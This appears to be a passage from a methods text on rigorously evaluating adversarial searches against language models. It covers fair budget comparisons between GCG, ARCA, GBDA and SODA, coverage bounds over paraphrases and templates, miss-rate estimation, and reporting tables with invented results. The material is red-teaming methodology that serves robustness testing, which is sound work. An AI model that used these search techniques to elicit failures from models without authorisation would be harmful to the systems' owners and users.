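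A longer list of substitutes can greatly increase a search's success rate by itself. Suppose each substitute in a ten-slot template has a 1% chance of causing a failure on its own. With 8 substitutes per slot, a program that tries all 80 single-slot changes finds a failure in 55% of such templates. With 50 per slot, the same program finds one in 99%. A comparison of two algorithms must therefore use the same template, lists, constraints and starting inputs for both.

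The methods being compared also need the same budget, measured in units that include all the work. Counting only forward passes, for example, leaves out about two thirds of the compute in a GBDA step. Skapars and colleagues matched running times, choosing the number of GCG and ARCA steps so that the longest runs took about as long as SODA's. Running time includes all the work, but it also depends on how efficiently each program is written. It is safest to report queries, gradients and time, and to give success rates at several budgets, because Yoo and colleagues found in their benchmark that the ranking of methods can change as the budget grows.

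Chance can also make one of two equally good searches look better. If each succeeds in 40% of runs, a single run of each will show a difference 48% of the time. Ben-Tov and Sharif reduced this problem when they compared two implementations of GCG. They ran both on 15 tasks with three random seeds each, which gave 45 matched pairs. Both programs in a pair started from the same random tokens and used the same number of steps and candidates, so neither had an easier task or a luckier start. Three seeds on one task reveal little about other tasks, so a claim about searches in general needs many tasks as well as several seeds.

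If neither method beats the random baseline recommended earlier, the choice between them hardly matters.

### When a partial search gives a guarantee

A search that finds no failures can also rule out failures on inputs it never tested, provided the tested inputs leave no large gaps. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this for paraphrases, using a second model to measure how far each paraphrase is from the original in meaning. Suppose the maximum allowed distance is 1, and every allowed paraphrase, except those near the limit, is within 0.1 of a tested one. If no tested paraphrase flips the label, then no paraphrase within 0.8 of the original does either. The proof treats the classifier as linear near the original text, so the result holds only approximately and for small changes. The number of paraphrases needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the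 meaning can vary.

For a template, edit distance can be used to bound the wrong label's probability on untested assignments. Suppose changing one slot never moves that probability by more than 0.15. If every assignment is at most one change away from a tested one, and the highest probability among the tested assignments is 0.30, then the probability is at most 0.45 for every assignment.

Each tested assignment of the running template covers itself and its 40 neighbours, so covering every assignment takes at least 238,186 tests. An error-correcting code can cover them all with 390,625 tests, 25 times fewer than enumeration, by using a Hamming code on six of the slots and every filling of the other four. But the limit of 0.15 on the effect of a single change must be proved for the network, because measuring only a sample of changes could miss a larger effect elsewhere.

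### Measuring the miss rate and reporting the result

Without such a proof, a tester can still estimate how often the heuristic misses failures by running it on smaller versions of the template. A tester could use the following procedure for the template with 20 slots and five tokens in each.

1. Choose 13 slots at random and fix each at a random token. The other seven allow 78,125 assignments, which take 78 seconds at 1,000 queries a second. Make 100 such small templates, which take just over two hours in total.
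2. Enumerate each one and record whether it contains a failure, along with its highest score.
3. Run the heuristic on each, with the settings planned for the full template. The miss rate is the share of small templates with a failure in which the heuristic finds none.
4. Run the heuristic on the full template from several starting points, and run a random search with the same number of queries.

Suppose 40 of the small templates contain a failure and the heuristic finds a failure in 34 of them. The miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. If none of the small templates contains a failure, the tester can instead check how often the heuristic reaches the highest score, and how far short it falls when it doesn't.

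The miss rate may be much higher on the full template than on a small one. A beam search of width 8 tests up to 700 assignments of a small template, almost 1% of the total, but at most 6,160 assignments of the full template, about one in 15 billion.

The small templates also leave out the failures that are hardest to find. If a failure requires particular tokens in 12 of the 20 slots, every small template fixes at least five of those slots. The chance that these fixed slots all hold the required tokens is at most 1 in 3,125. The 100 small templates would therefore probably contain no such failure, and the miss rate would describe only failures that need fewer slots.

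Skapars and colleagues' results show how quickly a miss rate can rise. The table gives the share of inputs that SODA failed to recover exactly.

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0% | 1.5% | 13.3% | 86.4% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.7% | 6.3% | 70.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.2% | 57.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

A tester who stopped at five tokens on GPT-2 would have measured a miss rate of 6.3%, but at ten tokens the search missed almost everything. The miss rate may rise less steeply on a template. In these tests, each extra token multiplied the number of possible inputs by the vocabulary size, but there was still only one solution. In a template, if a failure depends on only two slots, adding more slots doesn't change the fraction of inputs that fail. Measuring the miss rate at each number of free slots from four to eight would show whether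 it is rising, though a flat trend could still turn upwards later, as it did on TinyStories.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend reporting every failed search along with the procedure used. A report on the 20-slot template might contain the following entries, with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Space | 20 slots, 5 tokens each, no constraints, 95 trillion assignments |
| Goal | probability of the wrong label above 0.5 |
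| Search and budget | beam search of width 8 from 10 random starts, at most 61,600 queries |
| Successes | none in 10 runs, highest score 0.38 |
| Random search | none in 61,600 draws, highest score 0.31 |
| Bound on failures | at most 0.005% of assignments, with 95% confidence |
| Miss rate | 6 of 40 small templates with seven free slots |
| Enumerated in full | all 76,081 inputs within three changes of the original |

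The bound in the sixth row comes only from the random draws. The beam search's queries can't tighten it, because each round depends on the scores from the previous one, so the tested assignments are not a random sample. Even with the bound, up to 4.6 billion assignments could fail.
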